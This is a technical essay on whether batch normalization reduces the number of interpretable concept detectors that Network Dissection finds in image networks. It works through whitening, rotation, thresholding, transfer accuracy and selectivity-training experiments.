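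ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which had the most unique detectors in the architecture comparison, both use batch normalization. A batch-normalized network can therefore have many detectors. The comparison included no versions of these two networks without batch normalization, so it is unknown whether they would have had more detectors without it.

A matched test would not need many networks. Morcos and colleagues trained four copies of each version, and the same number would be enough for a detector count. If batch normalization had no effect, the chance that all four batch-normalized networks would have fewer unique detectors than all four others is

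$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{1}{70}$$

or about 1.4%, compared with 20% for the single network of 2017. Measuring class selectivity in the same eight networks would also show whether the two kinds of specialization fall together.

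## Why batch normalization lowered the count

Bau and colleagues explain the lost detectors with what they call an intuition, which they did not test. They write that batch normalization "whitens" the activations at each layer, which evens out differences of scale and "allows a network to easily rotate axes of intermediate representations during training". The result may resemble the random rotations that removed 80% of the unique detectors from AlexNet's conv5. Zhou and colleagues repeat the explanation in the extended study, also without testing it.

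A rotation of the representation would explain why batch normalization lowered the count without lowering accuracy, because later layers can undo a rotation. This explanation works only if batch normalization whitens the activations, whitening leaves the network with no reason to prefer the unit axes, and training then moves concepts off those axes.

### Two channels with a correlation of 0.8

Whitened channels have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with one another, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix $I$. A rotation $Q$ of whitened activations changes nothing in that matrix:

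$$Q\,I\,Q^T = I$$

Every direction then has the same variance, and the unit axes no longer stand out by their scale.

Batch normalization stops short of this, because it treats each channel separately. Suppose that channel $a$ has a standard deviation of 10, channel $b$ has one of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, and standardizing each channel gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 4\\ 4 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

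The scales are now equal, but the correlation is still 0.8. In a direction at an angle $\theta$ from the axis of $a$, the variance is

$$\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta + 2(0.8)\sin\theta\cos\theta = 1 + 0.8\sin 2\theta$$

| Direction | Variance after batch normalization | Variance after full whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (channel $a$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 90° (channel $b$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
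| 135° | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The activations vary nine times as much along one diagonal as along the other. If a network rotated these channels by 45 degrees, the two new channels would have very different scales, and batch normalization would first rescale them to equal size. Without further correction, the network would not pass on a simple rotation of the old activations. The learned multipliers in batch normalization could make that correction, since they allow the channels to leave the step with different scales.

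How far real channels are from being whitened depends on their correlations, which neither Network Dissection study measured. Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledge that the normalized values "are not guaranteed to be Gaussian nor independent". *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) confirms that plain batch normalization leaves some dependence between channels. It introduces a variant that also pushes each channel towards a normal distribution, which made channels more independent across the networks' layers than plain batch normalization did.

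Even a fully whitened layer looks the same from every direction only if its activations are also normally distributed. For example, two independent channels that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability are perfectly whitened, but rotating them by 45 degrees gives channels that are 0 half the time and ±1.41 otherwise, so the old axes are easy to tell from the new ones. The 2025 comparison found that activations were close to normal at the start of training with or without the variant, but stayed that way throughout training only with it.

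### What still singles out the units

Batch normalization comes just before the ReLU. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before it gives a different result from rotating them after it. For example, the ReLU turns the activations $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If they are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$.

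The conjecture cannot be literally true, because a unit with a ReLU cannot output a negative number. In the rotation test, Bau and colleagues rotated activations that had already passed through the ReLU, and the results included many negative numbers. Training therefore cannot have produced an exact rotated copy of the baseline's conv5. At most, it could have produced units that respond to mixtures of concepts.

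*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides direct evidence that the activation function ties activations to particular axes. Bird trained small autoencoders without normalization on handwritten digits and small photographs, and applied the activation function along directions chosen in advance instead of along the units. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions. Bird then swept a cone of about 26 degrees around the planes between pairs of these directions and counted the activation vectors that fell inside it.

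After training, but not before, the count rose and fell in step with the chosen directions. The activations clustered around those directions and not around the units, even though the layer Bird measured had no activation function directly before it. The alignment must therefore have come from the learned weights. The networks were small, and clustering around an axis is not the same as detecting a concept such as a lamp, but the experiment identifies a cause of alignment that batch normalization does not remove.

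Bird lists normalization among the other parts of a network that could favour particular axes, but deliberately left it out of the experiments. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) also names normalizers as a possible influence, but studies only activation functions. By this reasoning, if rescaling each channel separately has any effect, it should make representations align more with the unit axes, whereas the whitening conjecture requires it to make them align less.

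A 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed single units and single random directions from AlexNet's conv5 and from the last stage of ResNet18, which uses batch normalization throughout. In both networks, removing a unit did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. The units of a batch-normalized network are therefore not an arbitrary set of axes, at least with respect to classes. The experiment could not show whether ResNet18 would have had better-aligned units without batch normalization.

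### Weights that can only turn

A weaker version of the conjecture survives these objections. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that batch normalization makes a unit's output independent of the overall size of its weights, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number $a$ multiplies the mean and the standard deviation too:

$$\mathrm{BN}(aWu) = \mathrm{BN}(Wu)$$

With batch normalization, the loss $L$ cannot depend on the length of a unit's weight vector $w$, so the gradient has no component along $w$ ($w \cdot \nabla_w L = 0$). Each training step turns the weight vector without directly strengthening or weakening the unit's response. Without batch normalization, a step can also make a unit respond more strongly to what it already detects.

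So in a sense, batch normalization makes it easier for units to change direction. But each unit turns separately, towards whatever direction lowers the loss, and that direction could represent a cleaner concept or a worse mixture of concepts. The turning also slows as the weights grow. Doubling a weight vector halves its gradient, so a step of plain gradient descent turns it through only a quarter of the angle.

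Randomly rotating the batch-normalized conv5 and recounting its detectors would show how much of the conjecture is right. If batch normalization had left AlexNet's units no better aligned with concepts than random directions, the rotation would barely reduce the count. If the rotation again removed most of the detectors, the units would still align with concepts better than random directions do, but with fewer of them. The published rotation tests of detector counts cover only AlexNets without batch normalization.

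### Could the score be missing detectors that are still there?

A short proof shows why a simple change in a unit's scale or offset cannot hide a detector from the scoring method.

Let a unit have activations $a$, and let $a' = sa + t$ be the same activations multiplied by a positive number $s$ and shifted by $t$. The unit's threshold $T$ is the value that its activations exceed 0.5% of the time. Since $a' > sT + t$ exactly when $a > T$,

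$$P(a' > sT + t) = P(a > T) = 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T' = sT + t$$

The method then enlarges the activation map. Each value in the enlarged map $S$ is an average of neighbouring activations $a_i$ with weights $v_i$ that add up to 1, so

$$S' = \sum_i v_i\,(s a_i + t) = sS + t$$

A pixel is in the new mask if $S' \geq T'$, which means $sS + t \geq sT + t$, or equivalently $S \geq T$. The mask and its IoU with every concept therefore stay the same. For example, halving all activations and adding 2 moves a threshold of 6 to 5. A pixel at 7 moves to 5.5 and stays in the mask, while a pixel at 5 moves to 4.5 and stays out.

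The algebra of a finished network makes the point stronger. After training, batch normalization uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so a unit with weights $w$ and input $u$ computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta \;=\; \tilde{w}\cdot u + \tilde{b}, \qquad \tilde{w} = \frac{\gamma\, w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \quad \tilde{b} = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

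A plain AlexNet with weights $\tilde{w}$ and offsets $\tilde{b}$ would have the same activations and detectors. Any network that Bau and colleagues could have obtained with batch normalization was therefore also possible without it, so batch normalization can lower the count only by changing which of these networks training produces.

### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that the shift acts on the final activations, but batch normalization shifts values before the ReLU. Scaling by a positive factor has the same effect before or after the ReLU, because $\max(0, sz) = s\max(0, z)$, but a shift changes which values become zero. Suppose two neighbouring positions have values of 10 and −6 before the ReLU, and the unit's threshold is 6. After the ReLU the values are 10 and 0, and the mask extends 40% of the way from the first position to the second. With a shift of 6, the values are 16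 and 0, the threshold is 12, and the mask extends only 25% of the way. Effects like this could move a unit with an IoU near the 0.04 cutoff across it, but they would hardly affect a strong detector.

Units that are almost always zero are a bigger problem. If a unit is active at only 0.3% of positions, it exceeds no positive value 0.5% of the time, so its threshold is 0. Taken literally, the published rule then puts every pixel in the mask, because every activation is at least 0. The unit's IoU with a concept is then the concept's share of all the pixels that the method compares. Each pixel has one of Broden's 11 colours, so a colour covers 9% on average and can easily pass the cutoff. There are 47 textures, so a texture covers about 2% and usually fails.

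A unit that is almost never active could be labelled "grey" whatever it responds to. If a shift before the ReLU made it active at 1% of positions, it would have a positive threshold and an ordinary mask, so its label would change. Morcos and colleagues found units that were never active in their CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalization. If the plain AlexNet had similar units, they could have added a few false colour detectors to its count, and batch normalization could have removed them. Because there are only 11 colour labels, this could explain only a small part of a large fall in unique detectors.

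The mean and standard deviation also need to be fixed during dissection. If the network computed them from each batch, the scale and offset would change between batches, and a single threshold per unit would no longer pick out the same pixels.

### Information spread over more units

Batch-normalized networks have lower class selectivity and smaller ablation losses, which suggests that they spread information over more units. Even if they do, this may not explain much about the lower detector count, because fewer detectors, lower selectivity and less reliance on single units could all have the same cause.

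Training noise is one possible cause. During training, batch normalization makes the output for an image depend on the other images in its batch, and the work on dropout suggested that redundant codes protect against noise. But the noise from batch normalization seems small. Bau and colleagues trained with batches of 256 images, so if each image counts as one value, the batch mean varies by about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 6%, of a standard deviation. Channel dropout, by comparison, deletes half the units.

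The noise affects some units more than others. Suppose a unit has the same positive activation for a share $p$ of the images and is zero for the rest. Its standard deviation within a batch is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the batch's images that activate it.

| Share of images that activate the unit | Active images in a batch of 256 | Variation in the unit's standard deviation between batches |
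|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 ± 3.5 | about 13% |
| 50% | 128 ± 8 | under 1% |

Batch normalization divides a unit's activations by their standard deviation over the batch, so the scale of a unit that responds only to lamps would vary much more during training than that of a unit that responds to half of all images. This could push a network towards units that respond more often. It would fit the finding by Morcos and colleagues that units in batch-normalized networks are less selective but carry more information about the class. They did not test this mechanism, but repeating the AlexNet experiment with larger batches would test it directly.

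Newer results show that losing selectivity in single units need not mean losing class information in the layer. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained two convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, using four random starting points for each version. One was a network with four convolutional layers for MNIST, and the other was a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. For each layer, they measured how well the training images separate by class, using the Davies-Bouldin index. If $d_i$ is the average distance of the images in class $i$ from the centre of that class, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres, the index for $k$ classes is

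$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{d_i + d_j}{D_{ij}}$$

A low index means that classes are compact and far apart. Batch normalization lowered the index in every layer of both networks except layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16.

The index uses only distances, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The index can therefore improve while fewer units line up with single classes, so its improvement does not contradict the results on selectivity. For the same reason, it gives no information about concept detectors.

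### Are the activations less sparse?

In a sparse layer, most activations are zero. A unit that is usually inactive is more likely to respond to just one thing, so batch normalization might reduce the number of detectors by making units active more often.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the effect on sparsity by counting exact zeros after the ReLU on 5,000 training images. The two networks gave opposite results.

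| | Network for MNIST | VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of batch normalization on sparsity | less sparse, except in the last layer | more sparse |
| Test accuracy with batch normalization | 99.20% | 85.99% |
| Test accuracy without it | 99.15% | 79.44% |
| Learning rate with and without it | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.0001 |

An earlier study of fully connected networks also found less sparse activations with batch normalization, which gives the MNIST result some support. But activations became sparser with batch normalization in VGG-16 on photographs, which is more like AlexNet on scenes than a digit classifier is. Without batch normalization, the sparsity of VGG-16 fell sharply in the final layers, which a dissection would normally score.

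This result is hard to apply directly to AlexNet because the two versions of VGG-16 had learning rates that differed by a factor of ten and test accuracies more than 6 points apart, whereas the two AlexNets' accuracies were half a point apart. Still, the explanation requires batch normalization to have a consistent effect on sparsity, and it does not. Network Dissection also scores a unit using only its strongest 0.5% of activations, so the unit could become active much more often without any change in its score.

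### Equal scales and faster training

*Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) compared 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. Without it, channel scales differed dramatically, and their average mean and variance grew almost exponentially with depth even before training. In a middle layer, some channels consistently had large gradients and others had tiny ones, a pattern that was much weaker with batch normalization.

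Mixing units could harm interpretability more when the units have equal scales. Suppose lamp unit $a$ has a standard deviation of 10, dog unit $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. If a new unit computes $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, the dog unit supplies only 0.25% of its variance, and the new unit will still look like a lamp detector. If both units have a standard deviation of 1, each supplies half of the variance, so the new unit mixes the two equally.

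There is no direct evidence for this mechanism, because Bjorck and colleagues did not look at concepts. Large differences in scale between channels could also reduce interpretability, if a few dominant channels did most of the learning and the others remained useless. In AlexNet without batch normalization, about 40% of conv5 units had a label, so learning was not confined to a handful of channels. Channels also probably differ less in scale in a network with five convolutional layers than in one with 110.

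Networks with and without batch normalization may also differ in learning rate. Bjorck and colleagues could train their normalized network with an initial rate of 0.1 for 165 passes through the data. The unnormalized network needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 passes, and was still less accurate. When they trained the normalized network at the same low rate, it did no better than the unnormalized one. They conclude that most of the benefit of batch normalization comes from the higher learning rate.

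A higher rate also makes training noisier. For a learning rate $\alpha$, a batch of $|B|$ images and a constant $C$ that depends on the network, they show that the expected squared error of one training step is at most

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{|B|}\,C$$

so a tenfold rate raises this limit a hundredfold. Noisier training might lead to a different set of units.

*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) disputes that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing large learning rates. In its experiments, normalized residual networks were more accurate at every batch size, but gained from large learning rates only when the batches were large. Both studies used residual networks, so neither shows what happened in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues do not report the learning rate of their batch-normalized network. If it was higher than the baseline's,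 that could have reduced the number of detectors.

Part of the drop may also be due to chance, since the 2017 result comes from a single batch-normalized network. The other explanations lead to different predictions, and a few more AlexNets would be enough to compare them.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Units no better than random axes | rotate the batch-normalized conv5 and score it again | little further loss of detectors |
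| Noise from the batch statistics | train with larger batches | more detectors |
| Equal channel scales in conv5 | normalize every convolutional layer except conv5 | conv5 recovers most of its detectors |
| Higher learning rate | use the baseline's learning rate with batch normalization | about as many detectors as the baseline |

### Why ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 still lead

The two networks with the most unique detectors, ResNet and DenseNet, both use batch normalization, which suggests that it doesn't generally make units hard to interpret. Their best units also match concepts well. Between them, the two networks have detectors for buses and airplanes with an IoU above 0.25, according to Zhou and colleagues' extended study.

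ResNet's larger layer explains some of its lead, but a higher share of its units also detect objects. After Places training, 38% of ResNet-152's units detect an object, compared with 32% of AlexNet's. After ImageNet training, the gap is wider, at 42% against 19%. These percentages count every such unit, even when several share a label, so they don't penalize large layers as the detector ratio does.

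These numbers do not show that batch normalization is harmless, because ResNet differs from AlexNet in many other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that batch normalization removes a third of the unique object detectors from any network. ResNet-152 would then have 126 without it instead of 84, and would lead the ranking either way. The current ranking would also be the same if batch normalization had no effect on ResNet. Morcos and colleagues raise a related concern, noting that Bau and colleagues counted concept-selective units across networks of different sizes and depths.

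Training ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 without batch normalization would separate the two cases, but a fair comparison would be difficult. Bjorck and colleagues' 110-layer network failed to train without batch normalization at the usual learning rate, so any comparison would also involve a different rate and much longer training.

Batch normalization may also affect residual networks differently. According to the 2020 paper, it biases each residual block towards the identity function, so a block changes its input very little at the start of training. A channel that responds to wheels after one block would then tend to respond to wheels after the next. AlexNet has no skip connections, so it could not benefit in this way. The ResNet units that Network Dissection scores are also sums over several blocks, and batch normalization does not directly rescale these sums. Either difference could make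 the loss smaller in a ResNet than in AlexNet, but the 2017 data are not enough to tell whether it did.

The ranking supports the limited conclusion that the width, depth or design of ResNet and DenseNet more than offsets any reduction in the count from batch normalization.

### Attempts to keep both benefits

Bau and colleagues called for ways to keep the advantages of batch normalization without losing interpretability. A year later, Zhou and colleagues wrote that finding a training method that improves both accuracy and the interpretability of single units was still an open problem.

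One possibility is to normalize less of the network. Bjorck and colleagues trained a ResNet with a single batch normalization layer, placed after the last residual block. It tolerated learning rates up to 0.03 and reached 90.1% test accuracy, a gain about two thirds as large as that from full batch normalization. They did not examine the units. The equivalent test for AlexNet would be to normalize only the layers after conv5 and check whether conv5 keeps its detectors.

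Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, took almost the opposite approach. They replaced a batch normalization layer with a module that standardizes the channels and also removes the correlations between them. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so the module can choose the rotation that aligns the axes with concepts the researchers picked in advance. They report that they could use the module in any layer of a network without hurting its accuracy, and that it gave a much clearer view of how the network learns concepts from layer to layer.

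Concept whitening therefore makes axes more interpretable by using whitening and rotation, the same two operations that were conjectured in 2017 to reduce interpretability. Whitening alone evidently does not destroy interpretability if something else determines the rotation. But this is a different question from the one Network Dissection addressed, because concept whitening aligns axes with concepts that people have supplied examples of, whereas AlexNet's lamp unit emerged from training on scene labels alone.

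Whitening also has a cost when concepts really do occur together. Lamps and beds both appear in bedrooms, so perfect detectors for them would be correlated, and whitened channels cannot be. For two concepts with a correlation of 0.8, the best pair of uncorrelated axes that treats both concepts equally has a correlation with its own concept of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+0.8}+\sqrt{1-0.8}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

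At a more typical correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.99, so the loss matters only for concepts that nearly always appear together.

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) adjusts for batch normalization instead of replacing it. The method divides a layer's filters into groups and adds a term to the training objective that compares the activation maps of randomly chosen pairs within each group. For this, it turns each map into a soft mask with values between 0 and 1. A channel's scale affects how sharp that mask is, so the method first converts the standardized activation $\hat{x}$ into

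$$\tau = \hat{x} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

which is the output of batch normalization, $\gamma\hat{x} + \beta$, divided by $\gamma$. If $\hat{x}$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, the output is 2 and $\tau$ is 4.

The paper describes this step as undoing batch normalization, and justifies it by saying that batch normalization is known to reduce interpretability. It cites the 2017 Network Dissection study for this claim, so it adds no independent evidence of the effect. The correction also could not restore lost detectors by itself, because dividing a unit's activations by a positive number leaves its IoU with every concept unchanged. Any gain in interpretability would have to come from the grouping term and its influence on training.

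## Detector counts and accuracy on new tasks

The accuracy figures so far measure networks on the tasks they were trained for. Batch normalization left that accuracy about the same while the number of detectors fell, but detectors might still matter when someone reuses a network for another task. Researchers often keep the trained layers of an image network and replace its final classifier with one trained on their own photographs. If object detectors are useful in general, networks with more of them should do better on new tasks, and Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 and reported that they do.

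### A linear classifier on the last convolutional layer

Bau and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and used the activations of its last convolutional layer as features. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier, on these features to recognise 40 kinds of human action, such as fishing and gardening, in photographs from action40. They measured accuracy on test photographs and averaged it over the classes.

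To separate one class from the rest, an SVM looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of photograph $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the photograph belongs to the class and −1 if it does not. The first term penalises large weights. The sum penalises photographs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Bau and colleagues set $C$ to 0.001, which puts much more emphasis on small weights than on fitting every training photograph. The classifier has no further layers, so it can do well only if a weighted sum of the features already separates the classes.

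They then plotted each network's accuracy on action40 against the number of unique object detectors in its last convolutional layer. They report a positive correlation and conclude that training tasks that produce more detectors "may also improve the discrimination ability of deep features". Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on indoor67 (67 kinds of indoor scene), sun397 (397 kinds of scene) and caltech256 (256 kinds of object), and again found a positive correlation. Neither study gives a correlation coefficient, so the scatter plots are the only evidence of how strong the trend is.

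The scale of the activations could affect the order of the networks. If a network's activations are all $s$ times larger, weights that are $s$ times smaller give the same scores, and the penalty on the weights shrinks by a factor of $s^2$. The classifier then behaves as if $C$ were $s^2$ times larger, so activations ten times larger would raise the effective $C$ from 0.001 to 0.1. Neither study mentions rescaling the features or choosing $C$ separately for each network.

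The other is layer size. A classifier on ResNet-152's features has eight times as many inputs as one on AlexNet's. Larger layers also tend to have more unique detectors, so part of the trend could come from layer size alone.

### A trend that can come from two groups

These plots include supervised networks, which learned from photographs with human labels, and self-supervised networks, which learned from tasks that need no labels, such as colouring grey photographs. Bau and colleagues note in their caption that the two kinds "clearly form two clusters". The supervised networks have more object detectors, and their features are much more accurate, according to Zhou and colleagues. Two such clusters produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors is unrelated to accuracy within each cluster.

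The following eight networks are invented.

| Invented network | Training | Unique object detectors | Accuracy on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | self-supervised | 5 | 20% |
| B | self-supervised | 5 | 30% |
| C | self-supervised | 15 | 20% |
| D | self-supervised | 15 | 30% |
| E | supervised | 50 | 50% |
| F | supervised | 50 | 60% |
| G | supervised | 70 | 50% |
| H | supervised | 70 | 60% |

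Across all eight networks, the correlation between detector count and accuracy on new tasks is 0.90. Among the self-supervised networks, the correlation is exactly zero, and those with 15 detectors are no more accurate than those with 5. The correlation is also zero among the supervised networks.

For two groups of equal size, the overall covariance of detectors $x$ and accuracy $y$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_1 + \mathrm{Cov}_2}{2} + \frac{\Delta x\,\Delta y}{4}$$

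where $\mathrm{Cov}_1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ are the covariances within the groups, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the gaps between the group averages. In the invented example, the first term is zero and the second is 50 × 30 / 4 = 375, so the whole correlation comes from the gaps.

Training on human labels could produce both gaps in the real plots. It encourages object detectors to form, and it may also teach a network many other things that help with new photographs, whether or not single units represent them. The plots also count only object detectors. Self-supervised networks had few of those but many texture detectors, so counting every kind of concept might have brought the clusters closer together.

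The correlation within the supervised group would be more informative, as would a comparison of networks with the same architecture and layer size. Another good test would be a self-supervised network whose features transfer as well as a supervised network's. If it had as few object detectors as the self-supervised networks of 2017, the detectors would not explain the difference in accuracy.

A linear SVM's accuracy also does not depend on whether concepts line up with single units. If a rotation $Q$ turns the features $x$ into $Qx$, the weights $Qw$ give the same scores as before, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w\cdot x$, and the same penalty, because $Qw$ has the same length as $w$. The classifier would therefore be exactly as accurate on AlexNet's rotated conv5, which had lost four fifths of its unique detectors. If the trend is more than a gap between two groups, something else about a network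 must both improve its features and produce detectors.

### The ResNet with fewer detectors and better features

The best features for action40 came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It has 75 unique object detectors, fewer than the 84 in the ResNet-152 trained on Places365, so this pair is an exception to the trend.

Zhou and colleagues found a wider pattern of this kind when they compared training sets.

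| Test collection | What the classes are | Training set that gave better features |
|---|---|---|
| action40 | human actions | ImageNet (for ResNet-152) |
| indoor67 | indoor scenes | Places |
| sun397 | scenes | Places |
| caltech256 | objects | ImageNet |

In both AlexNet and ResNet-152, training on Places gives more unique object detectors than training on ImageNet. It also gives better features for recognising scenes, but worse features for recognising objects. A network has the same number of detectors whichever dataset it is tested on, so no single count can predict both results.

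Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on how well a network's concepts suit the new task, as well as on how many concepts it has. Zhou and colleagues show what this could mean for a single photograph. The SVM's score for a class is a sum over the $N$ units of the layer,

$$s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n x_n$$

where $x_n$ is the total activation of unit $n$ and $w_n$ is its weight for that class, so the largest products $w_n x_n$ identify the units that contributed most. Using the ResNet-152 trained on Places365, they found that the units behind a correct "fishing" prediction detect people, trees, rivers and water. For a "gardening" photograph, they were detectors for people, arms, plates and potted plants. Another gardening photograph was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", because one unit responded to the ground as if it were a table.

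These examples show that the classifier can use concept detectors, and that the useful ones differ from class to class. A water detector helps recognise fishing but adds little for gardening, yet the total counts it as one detector in either case. The examples come from only one of the two ResNets, so they don't test the explanation for both. Without a way to measure suitability in advance, the explanation could account for any result. One could make it testable by counting only detectors for objects that appear in the action40 photographs and checking whether the ImageNet network has more of those.

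A simpler explanation for this pair may be that the count of unique detectors misses some of the distinctions that make the ImageNet network's features useful. That network has more object detectors in total, but many of them share Broden's single label for dogs.

### Retraining a network on the other data set

Zhou and colleagues also studied what happens to detectors during fine-tuning, when the whole trained network continues to learn on new data. They fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet. The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained on the new data from the start, and got there faster.

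In the network that switched to Places365, the number of unique object detectors first dropped and then kept rising. In the network that switched to ImageNet, the number slowly fell, even though the network was learning its new task well. So accuracy on a new task can rise within a single network while the number of detectors falls.

Slightly more than half of the conv5 units kept their concept: 139 of 256 in the switch to Places365 and 135 in the switch to ImageNet. Of the 117 units that changed in the switch to Places365, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour and 13 to a similar kind of object. The other 8 showed no clear pattern. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture". The new task thus determines which concepts the units detect, as the explanation for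 the ResNet pair requires.

### Better-matched units and easier photographs

Comparisons between networks involve many differences at once. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead examined the units of a single network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 with 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" extended Network Dissection so that a unit's label can be a logical formula. The method starts with single concepts and combines them using AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. For one unit labeled "bullring", the IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with a ten-concept formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. On average, the IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

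Mu and Andreas then measured how accurately the network classified the inputs on which each unit was active. Accuracy tended to be higher for units whose formulas matched their activations better. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units, and it was larger for longer formulas.

This result does not show that networks with more interpretable units are more accurate, because all 512 units belong to the same network, which has only one overall accuracy. The units differ in which photographs activate them. Suppose a network classifies 80% of bedrooms correctly but only 40% of other scenes. A clean bed detector is active mostly in bedrooms, so the network's accuracy is close to 80% when that unit is active. A unit that responds to a mixture of things is active in all kinds of scene, so the network's accuracy is closer to 40% when it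 is active. This difference would appear even if the network made no use of the bed detector. Scenes with a distinctive, easily named object may be easier to classify.

A unit can also score high without having a single meaning. A formula can join unrelated concepts with OR, and a unit that responds to all of them can match it well. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly sampled units by hand and judged 31% of them to be polysemantic.

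The same analysis gave the opposite result for a language model that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The better a formula explained a unit, the less accurate the model was when the unit was active, with a correlation of −0.60. Many well-explained units followed crude rules. One responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence, which the model treated as a sign of contradiction. When the first sentence described three women preparing a meal, changing the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly predict a contradiction.

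Mu and Andreas conclude that the direction of the relationship depends on the concepts one searches for. The labelled concepts in image networks are mostly things that people consider relevant to recognising scenes, while those in the language task are single words and word types, which are too simple to solve the task. A clear label can also reveal a shortcut in an image network. In the ResNet-18, a unit that detects non-blue water contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in this network and many others.

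These results do not show whether training a network to have more interpretable units would make it more accurate. Answering that requires an experiment that changes interpretability directly and then measures accuracy.

### Training class selectivity up or down

*Selectivity considered harmful*, by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, comes closest to such an experiment, although it changes class selectivity and does not measure overlap with concepts. With the term that Leavitt and Morcos added, the training objective is

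$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units, first within each convolutional layer and then across layers. Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative $\alpha$ penalises them. They trained 20 copies of each network for every value of $\alpha$, which makes chance differences between runs much less of a concern than in the 2017 comparisons.

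The table gives the results of lowering selectivity.

| Network and data | Selectivity without the term | Selectivity with the term | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 53.6%, up from 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
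| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

All three networks use batch normalization, which had already made units less selective in the DeepMind study that Morcos also led. Units can evidently become even less selective with little or no loss of accuracy.

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. The highly selective ResNet20s also had many dead units, which could have explained their lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos retrained them with an activation function that keeps units from dying. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy barely recovered.

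Network Dissection uses only a unit's strongest responses, so the relevance of this result to concept detectors depends on what the term did to those responses. In principle, a constant shift in all activations could lower selectivity and leave the strongest responses in place, as with batch normalization. Leavitt and Morcos ruled this out as the full explanation with a second measure, the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that belonged to the most common class. A constant shift would not change which images these are, but the share also fell, so the strongest responses had become more mixed across classes.

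A unit that responds to several classes can still be a good concept detector. Leavitt and Morcos did not dissect their networks, so it is unknown whether the number of detectors fell along with selectivity.

When Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity only in the first three layers, ResNet18 became more accurate and ResNet20 stayed about the same. Lowering it only in the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only at weak settings, and it made ResNet20 less accurate. Less selective units therefore seem to help mostly in early layers, where few units detect objects, rather than in the last layers, which Network Dissection usually scores.

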